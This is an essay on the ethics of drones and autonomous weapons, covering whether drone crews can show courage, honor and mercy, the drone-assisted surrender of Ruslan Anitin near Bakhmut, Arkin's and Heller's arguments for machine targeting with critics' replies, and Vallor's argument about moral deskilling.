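Sparrow treats honor as a concern for how well one lives up to one's ideals, which depends partly on how one appears to other people. A remote crew never meets enemy fighters or the civilians around them, so it loses two groups whose respect might have kept its standards high. Sparrow draws here on Olsthoorn's work on honor. Olsthoorn describes the contempt of Pakistani villagers, which shows how people on the ground judge the crews' honor but does not show that the crews behaved badly.

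Sparrow admits that the feeling that remote killing is dishonorable is "remarkably hard to unpack," since he agrees that war need not be fair. He suspects that it reflects a worry about the long run, because people who need courage to fight will fight only for causes they think are worth it. Strawser objects that this would require states to give up any weapon that gives them a large advantage. Sparrow answers that Strawser is confusing unilateral disarmament with arms control. A state may be right to use its best weapon and still have good reason to negotiate a limit on everyone's use of it. This answer is fair, but it replaces a complaint about honor with a prediction about how often states will go to war.

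Sparrow's more distinctive concern is that armed forces may run short of brave soldiers. He doubts that remote weapons can occupy territory or win over a population, so armies will still need such soldiers on the ground. But virtues need practice, and a generation trained at consoles may get too little. The same concern would apply to autonomous weapons if they took over enough dangerous work, however they chose targets.

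### Whether moral courage is martial

Jesse Kirkpatrick replied that critics of drones think too narrowly about danger. According to Sparrow's 2015 chapter, Kirkpatrick argued that crews risk psychological injury and need moral courage, the willingness to make personal sacrifices to do what is right. They may need this courage either to kill or to refuse an order to kill.

Sparrow concedes much of this. He cites two studies that found drone operators had mental health problems, including symptoms of post-traumatic stress, at rates similar to pilots of manned aircraft. But he denies that trauma proves courage. A person can fire without qualms and be horrified afterwards, perhaps partly because he had none. Some accounts of what crews feel at the time describe operators who struggle with the decision after watching a target for weeks, while others describe crews eager to attack.

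Sparrow's main answer is that this kind of courage is mostly not martial. Medics and chaplains also risk psychological injury, and a military accountant may need moral courage to refuse a corrupt order. Refusing to kill is closer to a soldier's work, but if that were the highest martial courage, conscientious objectors and deserters might have the most of it. Sparrow allows one exception, for an operator who kills fully aware of how grave the act is.

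Rebera and Wood describe the exchange as a deadlock, and part of it is about whether to use the word "martial" for the operator's courage. The answer may determine who gets a medal, but we can't tell from it whether he will refuse to bomb a wedding. Moral courage matters more for that. Olsthoorn has argued that moral courage correlates only weakly, if at all, with physical courage, and that military training should give moral courage more attention.

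### How much the virtues change

Rebera and Wood ask how far technologies that radically reduce risk disturb the martial virtues. They consider two strong answers. The first, which they associate with Sparrow, is that armed forces must substantially revise their idea of the virtues or replace some of them. The second, drawn from Marcus Schulzke and Neil Renic, is that soldiers who fight in safety should rely mainly on rules. Schulzke argues that rules are clearer and easier to enforce than virtues, and that a remote crew has the time and calm to apply demanding rules.

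Rebera and Wood argue, against Sparrow, that courage was never only about bodily harm. They cite the psychologist Norman Dixon, a veteran of the Second World War, who observed that most men fear disgrace more than death or injury. They add that soldiers learn loyalty to a regiment or a constitution as well as to the man beside them, so a crew that protects distant troops can be loyal to them. On honor, they point out that soldiers may fire on a routed enemy who cannot shoot back, because he may regroup and attack again. This comparison is weaker than the others, because a routed enemy who regroups may endanger the soldiers chasing him but not a remote crew in Nevada.

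Their reply to Schulzke is more convincing. Virtue and rules both give clear guidance in easy cases, but interpreting a rule in a hard case takes practical wisdom, the ability to see what matters in a situation and judge what to do. They conclude that the disruption is modest. Because safe soldiers can think more carefully than soldiers under fire, we should excuse fewer of their mistakes. Safe soldiers will also need some less traditional virtues, such as a healthy suspicion of an algorithm's output.

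The theologian Nigel Biggar raises the same issue in *An Ethic of Military Uses of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), asking how fighters can maintain fortitude and chivalry at a safe distance. Fortitude includes endurance as well as boldness, and a Nevada crew that watches a village for weeks, kills a man there and then has to look at what it did may need plenty of endurance.

Rebera and Wood's conclusion fits that crew well. It fits the Ukrainian pilot less well, since he has to think under threat of shelling and needs physical courage too. The person who launches an autonomous weapon may have plenty of time to think, but will know less about whoever it eventually attacks. Nobody exercises courage of any kind when the weapon fires, though an operator may show courage earlier, by carrying it forward under fire or by refusing to launch it.

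Autonomous weapons lack physical courage, but this is no great loss in itself. We value courage because fear can keep people from doing what they should, and a machine has no fear to overcome. The loss of moral courage is more serious, because an absent operator cannot refuse the particular attack that the weapon is about to make.

### Heller, Schwarz and Renic on risk

In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller attacks the claim that "only humans risk," according to which a machine cannot legitimately kill because it has nothing to sacrifice. Elke Schwarz and Neil Renic replied in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025) that few critics of autonomous weapons hold this view. Heller has since responded.

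Heller did not invent the claim, since Riza holds a version of it and Kahn's principle seems to imply it. Rebera and Wood note that Renic himself has argued against some drone strikes on the ground that riskless killing fits badly with just war theory. But his argument concerned drones, which have human crews.

Schwarz and Renic seem to be right about most critics of autonomous weapons. The ICRC's position concentrates on unpredictable effects, and Pope Leo XIV's on human control. When Sparrow set autonomous weapons aside in 2013, he listed three special worries about them: that they might make war more likely, that responsibility for the deaths they caused would be unclear, and that they might turn on their makers. Only the first worry has much to do with soldiers' safety, and it concerns what governments will do rather than whether a machine has earned the right to kill.

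The wider case against autonomous weapons is stronger without the claim that the right to kill requires personal risk, because risk does not separate these weapons from others. A rule against killing in safety would forbid what the Nevada crew does, and probably the firing of cruise missiles by sailors far out at sea, but it would not forbid an infantryman in a trench under shellfire from releasing an autonomous drone.

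## Mercy and judgment when machines select targets

Other weapons also keep the attacker safe, but autonomous weapons may differ in that no one can show mercy or use judgment at the moment of attack. In the strict sense, soldiers show mercy when compassion leads them to spare someone they would be justified in killing. Sparing a prisoner does not count, because the law requires it.

Sparrow doubted that even drone crews could be merciful. As Rebera and Wood explain his view, compassion is a response to a particular person in a particular place, and a screen may not convey enough of the target's humanity to arouse it. Crews also make decisions as a team, so a pilot who wants to hold back may not be free to. If Sparrow were right, replacing drone crews with autonomous weapons would cause little further loss of mercy.

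### The surrender of Ruslan Anitin

On May 9, 2023, Ukrainian drones were dropping small explosives on a Russian trench near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine. Ruslan Anitin, a 30-year-old conscript, was in the trench. Fakty's *We are like hamsters in a maze* (2023), an interview with him in captivity, recounts that when an armed drone hovered overhead again, he threw his rifle aside, raised his crossed arms and begged for his life. The crew suspected a trap but hesitated, and officers of Ukraine's 92nd Mechanized Brigade conferred. Colonel Pavlo Fedosenko then gave the order, "Try to take him alive," according to DroneXL's *Drones of mercy russian soldier surrenders* (2023).

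The crew dropped a note asking Anitin to surrender and follow a drone. He did so while Russian soldiers fired at his back, according to Ukrinform's *Russian soldier surrenders to Ukraine's drone near Bakhmut* (2023). The pilot said afterwards, "even though he has killed our boys, I still felt sorry for him."

Rebera and Wood use the case to answer Sparrow, and it works as a reply about drones. The pilot felt compassion for a man he saw only on a screen, and the officers he worked with chose to spare him. But it is a doubtful example of mercy in the strict sense. The drones were bombing Anitin while he was still a lawful target, and he had clearly expressed an intention to surrender before the crew hesitated. The laws of war forbid attacking anyone who has done that, so the pilot's compassion mainly helped him do what the law required.

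The crew did more than a ban on shooting would have required. They found a way to communicate with Anitin and led him out under fire. The commander of the drone unit called this "a charitable act."

Ukrainian forces have since taken more prisoners in this way. In February 2025, nine Russians surrendered to a drone carrying a loudspeaker. That June, a soldier raised his hands to an attack drone, and its pilot guided him to Ukrainian positions instead of killing him. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian troops capture Russian soldier using FPV drone* (2025) quotes the pilot's brigade, which said it acted "in line with humanitarian law" and did not mention charity. The Kyiv Post reported that a drone brought a bottle of water and a note to a wounded Russian whose side had abandoned him. The water was partly an inducement to surrender, but it was also a kindness that a rule against shooting would not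 have produced.

In 2026 President Volodymyr Zelenskyy said that Russians had surrendered a position to ground robots and drones with no Ukrainian infantry present. 404 Media's *Ukraine Says Russians are Surrendering to Robots* could not match this to a known operation. The most likely match was an assault near Kharkiv, after which Ukrainian troops reported finding corpses. People controlled the flying drones in the earlier cases, and Zelenskyy did not say that the robots chose their own targets. These surrenders are therefore evidence about remotely controlled machines.

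### The same trench with an autonomous weapon

If an autonomous weapon that could not recognize surrender had been targeting soldiers in Anitin's trench, it would have kept attacking until he was dead. Whoever sent such a weapon to a place where soldiers might surrender would be to blame. The law already forbids this, so objecting to it doesn't require a theory of mercy.

Heller argues that to recognize a surrender, an autonomous weapon would mostly need to recognize objects and gestures. Surrender legally depends on how a soldier acts, whatever he privately intends, and there are few accepted signs, such as laying down arms and raising both hands, or waving a white flag. Heller adds that a machine with no instinct for self-preservation could wait longer than a frightened soldier to see whether the surrender was a trick.

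In *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, Schwarz and Renic reply that Heller relies on companies' claims about their products. One figure, nearly 95 percent accuracy in recognizing weapons, comes from a promotional video for a scanner meant for shopping malls and hotels. Camera angle, weather and differences between people make human actions harder to classify. These are good reasons to test a weapon in realistic conditions before trusting it to recognize surrenders. But machine vision keeps improving, which will weaken any objection that depends on its failures.

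A weapon that recognized Anitin's gesture and held its fire would have given him most of what he asked for, but it would have left him in a trench with his own side ready to shoot him. Designers could add rules for that too, to make the weapon call a human operator or lead the man to safety. Ukraine already has a procedure for much of this. Under its "I Want to Live" program, a Russian soldier can arrange a surrender by text message, wait for a drone and follow it with his hands up. Such rules can reproduce many acts of kindness, provided someone thinks of them in advance.

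Discretionary mercy matters most when the rules permit killing. Heller discusses Michael Walzer's example of an incident at Anzio, Italy, during the Second World War. Some British soldiers saw a German who was enjoying the spring weather and had forgotten he was exposed to their fire. They debated whether to kill him and decided to scare him away. The law allowed them to shoot, so a weapon programmed only with the law would have fired.

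Their sergeant thought they should have killed him, since he would now tell his friends where the British trenches were. Heller agrees that mercy can do harm. The spared man may kill someone later, and an army whose soldiers often refused to shoot would lose, even if it was defending its country from aggression. Defenders of mercy accept that it is sometimes a mistake. Alex Leveringhaus, whom Heller is answering, would not extend it to a militia on its way to a massacre. A person can weigh the danger of sparing a particular man, but a machine's designer has to set the policy for all such men beforehand.

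The loss of mercy is real, but its size is unknown because nobody knows how often soldiers spare lawful targets. Heller cites a figure from Vietnam suggesting that about 90 percent of soldiers fire at the enemy in combat. An earlier claim of 15 percent was based on interviews from the Second World War, but historians have since questioned how the interviewer arrived at it. Neither number measures mercy, because a soldier may also fail to fire out of fear or because he cannot see anyone.

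### Fear, anger and the Iraq survey

Riza valued the empathy that makes a soldier hesitate, but soldiers also bring fear and a desire for revenge to the battlefield. The roboticist Ronald Arkin builds his case for autonomous weapons on this. Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), gives six reasons why robots might one day obey the laws of war better than soldiers do:

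- They need not protect themselves, so they can hold fire when unsure of a target.
- They may have better sensors than human eyes and ears.
- Designers can leave out anger and fear.
- They need not twist new information to fit what they already expect, as people do under stress. Arkin notes that this habit may have contributed to the US Navy's shooting down of an Iranian airliner in 1988.
- They can combine information from many sources faster than a person can.
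- When they work beside soldiers, they could report misconduct, and their presence might discourage it.

Arkin does not expect robots to behave perfectly, and in 2010 he thought it too early to tell whether his own project would succeed.

His main evidence about soldiers is a survey that a US Army mental health team carried out in Iraq in August and September 2006, the first in its series to ask about battlefield ethics. The team questioned 1,320 soldiers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health*, along with a group of Marines. About 10 percent of those surveyed reported mistreating noncombatants. As Wood (2007), in *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings*, explains, this meant stealing from them, hitting or kicking them, or damaging their property unnecessarily. The answers on attitudes were worse:

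| Statement | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that noncombatants should be treated with dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Agreed that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents | 17% | 17% |
| Did not agree that they would report a comrade who injured or killed an innocent noncombatant | 45% | 60% |

Gale Pollock, the Army's acting surgeon general, told reporters that the troops who had such thoughts did not act on them, and she credited their leaders. Her claim is hard to reconcile with the tenth of troops who reported mistreating people, but she was right that attitudes differ from conduct.

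The survey supports Arkin's point about anger, since angry troops were about twice as likely to report mistreating noncombatants. It is weaker evidence about unlawful killing, because its definition of mistreatment did not include killing. Soldiers who search houses and guard checkpoints have the most opportunity to kick someone or wreck a home, and an armed drone would not replace them. An unarmed robot could also report misconduct.

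Heller also cites experiments on the decision to shoot. In one, highly anxious police officers made almost twice as many wrong decisions as calmer officers, and fired on roughly one surrendering suspect in five. He finds that most attempts to train people out of such errors have failed. *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* quotes his conclusion that, in complying with the laws of war, "humans are the problem, not the solution." Heller would have people test and certify a weapon calmly beforehand instead of trying to control it during an attack.

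Heller is right that compassion cannot prevent honest mistakes. He cites an estimate that misidentification caused 70 percent of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq. A machine that identified people more accurately could save many more lives than occasional mercy does. But his evidence, like Arkin's, is mostly about human failings, and is of little use in predicting how a particular weapon would perform in a city full of frightened people. Schwarz and Renic fairly object that Heller compares real soldiers with an ideal machine.

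### Killing without passion

Renic and Schwarz, in *Crimes of Dispassion*, accept that enraged and frightened soldiers commit atrocities, but argue that Arkin and others overlook atrocities committed without rage. In the Boer War, British commanders organized their drives against guerrillas like a sporting shoot and measured success by a weekly "bag" of killed, wounded and captured. In Vietnam, the US command measured progress by body count, which encouraged troops to treat almost anyone in local dress as an enemy. A US medic who served there called the system "a real incentivizing of death." Renic and Schwarz also discuss the Nazi camps as an extreme case of systematic killing, but say that autonomous weapons are not morally equivalent to genocide.

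To explain how ordinary people take part in violence, Renic and Schwarz draw on the psychologist Herbert Kelman, who described three processes that weaken moral restraint. People more readily condone violence when a legitimate authority approves it. Routine gives them fewer occasions to ask whether what they are doing is right, and they feel less restraint toward victims they no longer see as human. Renic and Schwarz think autonomous weapons intensify each process, because operators defer to a computer they do not fully understand, follow a set procedure, and see the target as a statistical match.

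Arkin himself lists pressure for a high body count among the causes of war crimes. He answers that artificial intelligence has no desire for revenge or punishment, nor any of the other motives behind civilian deaths. That may be true of the weapon, but a commander who wants a high body count can still use it to get one.

The history is less useful for deciding whether removing the human makes matters worse, because people did the killing in all of these cases. People also did the killing in the US drone program, another of their examples, where the standards for choosing targets slipped over time. Barack Obama later said that the machinery "started becoming too easy." These cases mainly show that a person at the trigger is a poor safeguard when the whole organization is pushing toward more killing.

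Project Maven, a US targeting system, raises the same doubt. It sifts data and suggests targets, and Schwarz and Renic cite a Bloomberg report that a human could approve as many as 80 in an hour, or one every 45 seconds. Because a person still approves each target, Maven in this use is a decision aid and not an autonomous weapon. Heller could accept the example, since he also thinks that human control during an attack is often an illusion. But he would move the human decision to an earlier stage, while Schwarz and Renic would keep machines from taking over the decision at all.

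### Orders that nobody refuses

Human soldiers can also refuse an unlawful order. Duncan Purves and his coauthors, whom Heller quotes, argue that a machine without moral judgment cannot resist an immoral order. Heller replies that designers could build in the basic laws of war so that no operator could override them. In Arkin's design, changing the permanent rules would require permission from two people. A weapon of this kind would never attack anyone it had classified as a civilian, even if its operator wanted it to.

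Soldiers do not reliably refuse illegal orders. Heller cites a study of severely sleep-deprived Norwegian cadets in which 59 percent were willing to obey an order to shoot at people who had not been positively identified as combatants. He adds that armed groups deliberately kill so many civilians each year that soldiers seem far more likely to carry out illegal orders than to disobey them.

A built-in rule would protect against a rogue operator or an angry platoon. It would do much less against a government that had decided on a massacre, because that government would control the software and could choose both people whose permission was needed. The government could also keep the rule but change who counted as a civilian, as the Nuer leaders did in South Sudan. Many soldiers would accept the new definition, but some might not, and a large massacre needs many people to cooperate. With autonomous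 weapons, a few loyal technicians might be enough. Heller's figures on mass killing therefore favor machines less clearly than he suggests, since many such killings are deliberate policy rather than failures of self-control.

The crew of a remotely piloted aircraft can still decline to fire. An operator with 45 seconds to approve a computer's suggestion is less likely to refuse, because they may not realize there is anything to refuse.

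### Moral deskilling

Moral deskilling is the loss of ethical judgment when people no longer practice the decisions that develop it. The philosopher Shannon Vallor applied the idea to armed forces. The argument of Vallor (2013), in *The Future of Military Virtue*, runs:

1. Military virtues require moral skill, which people acquire only through repeated practice.
2. Autonomous weapons take over the decisions about force in which soldiers get that practice.
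3. Supervising a machine is not an adequate substitute.
4. So soldiers' moral skills will decay, and their virtues with them.

Vallor thinks the public would lose something as well. The expectation that soldiers act with honor and compassion helps distinguish military force from criminal or mercenary violence. It also lets a society welcome its soldiers home and preserves some of the trust that former enemies need to live in peace. She grants for the sake of argument that machines might make better decisions than soldiers, but still considers the loss serious. Similarly, people might regret losing craft skills even if factories made equally good furniture.

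The survey that Arkin uses complicates Vallor's first premise. It found that combat experience, particularly losing a team member, was associated with more ethical violations. Soldiers who had seen the most fighting had presumably made the most decisions about force, so practice alone does not produce virtue. This is consistent with Vallor's view, because she follows Aristotle in holding that beginners need a virtuous person to imitate. Her argument therefore depends on how well armies guide their soldiers' practice. In the same survey, 28 percent of soldiers and 31 percent of Marines said they had faced ethical situations they did not know how to respond to, despite their training.

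Whether the second premise holds depends on what the weapon does. A weapon that targets infantry takes away a great deal of moral practice, while a gun that shoots down missiles takes away none, because nobody learns compassion by shooting at missiles. A Predator drone crew still gets that practice, so moral deskilling is mainly a worry about autonomous weapons and decision aids. Vallor discusses an algorithm, developed at West Point, that ranks members of a terrorist network as targets. If commandos raided a house because the algorithm had selected it, people would do the fighting, but nobody would have practiced judging who deserved to be a target.

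Vallor's case for the third premise is persuasive. A supervisor may have a fraction of a second to veto an attack, may be watching dozens or hundreds of machines, and will tend to trust the computer. Overruling it wisely takes experience of making such decisions, which supervisors no longer get because the machine makes them. The same difficulty affects Heller's plan to certify weapons in advance. The certifiers would have plenty of time to think, but they would still need to learn what a good decision looks like. Vallor doubts that textbooks or simulators could teach them, because neither has the moral gravity of a real decision.

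The conclusion is a prediction, and Vallor herself calls deskilling an empirical question. She notes that office computers often freed workers for more demanding tasks, and her examples of lost skill come mostly from machinists and nurses. Deskilling can also have other causes. She credits Don Howard with the point that an army can discourage moral reasoning by giving soldiers legalistic templates and decision trees. Using body counts to measure success in Vietnam did similar damage without autonomous weapons. An institution that wants its officers to think can keep them practicing. Vallor replies that automation may make existing defects much worse.

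She proposes using automated weapons only where human judgment is consistently and gravely inadequate, and using artificial intelligence elsewhere to give soldiers better information or feedback on their decisions. Missile defense probably passes this test, because people react too slowly. An attack on a trench usually would not, and the officers who decided Anitin's fate had enough time to discuss it.
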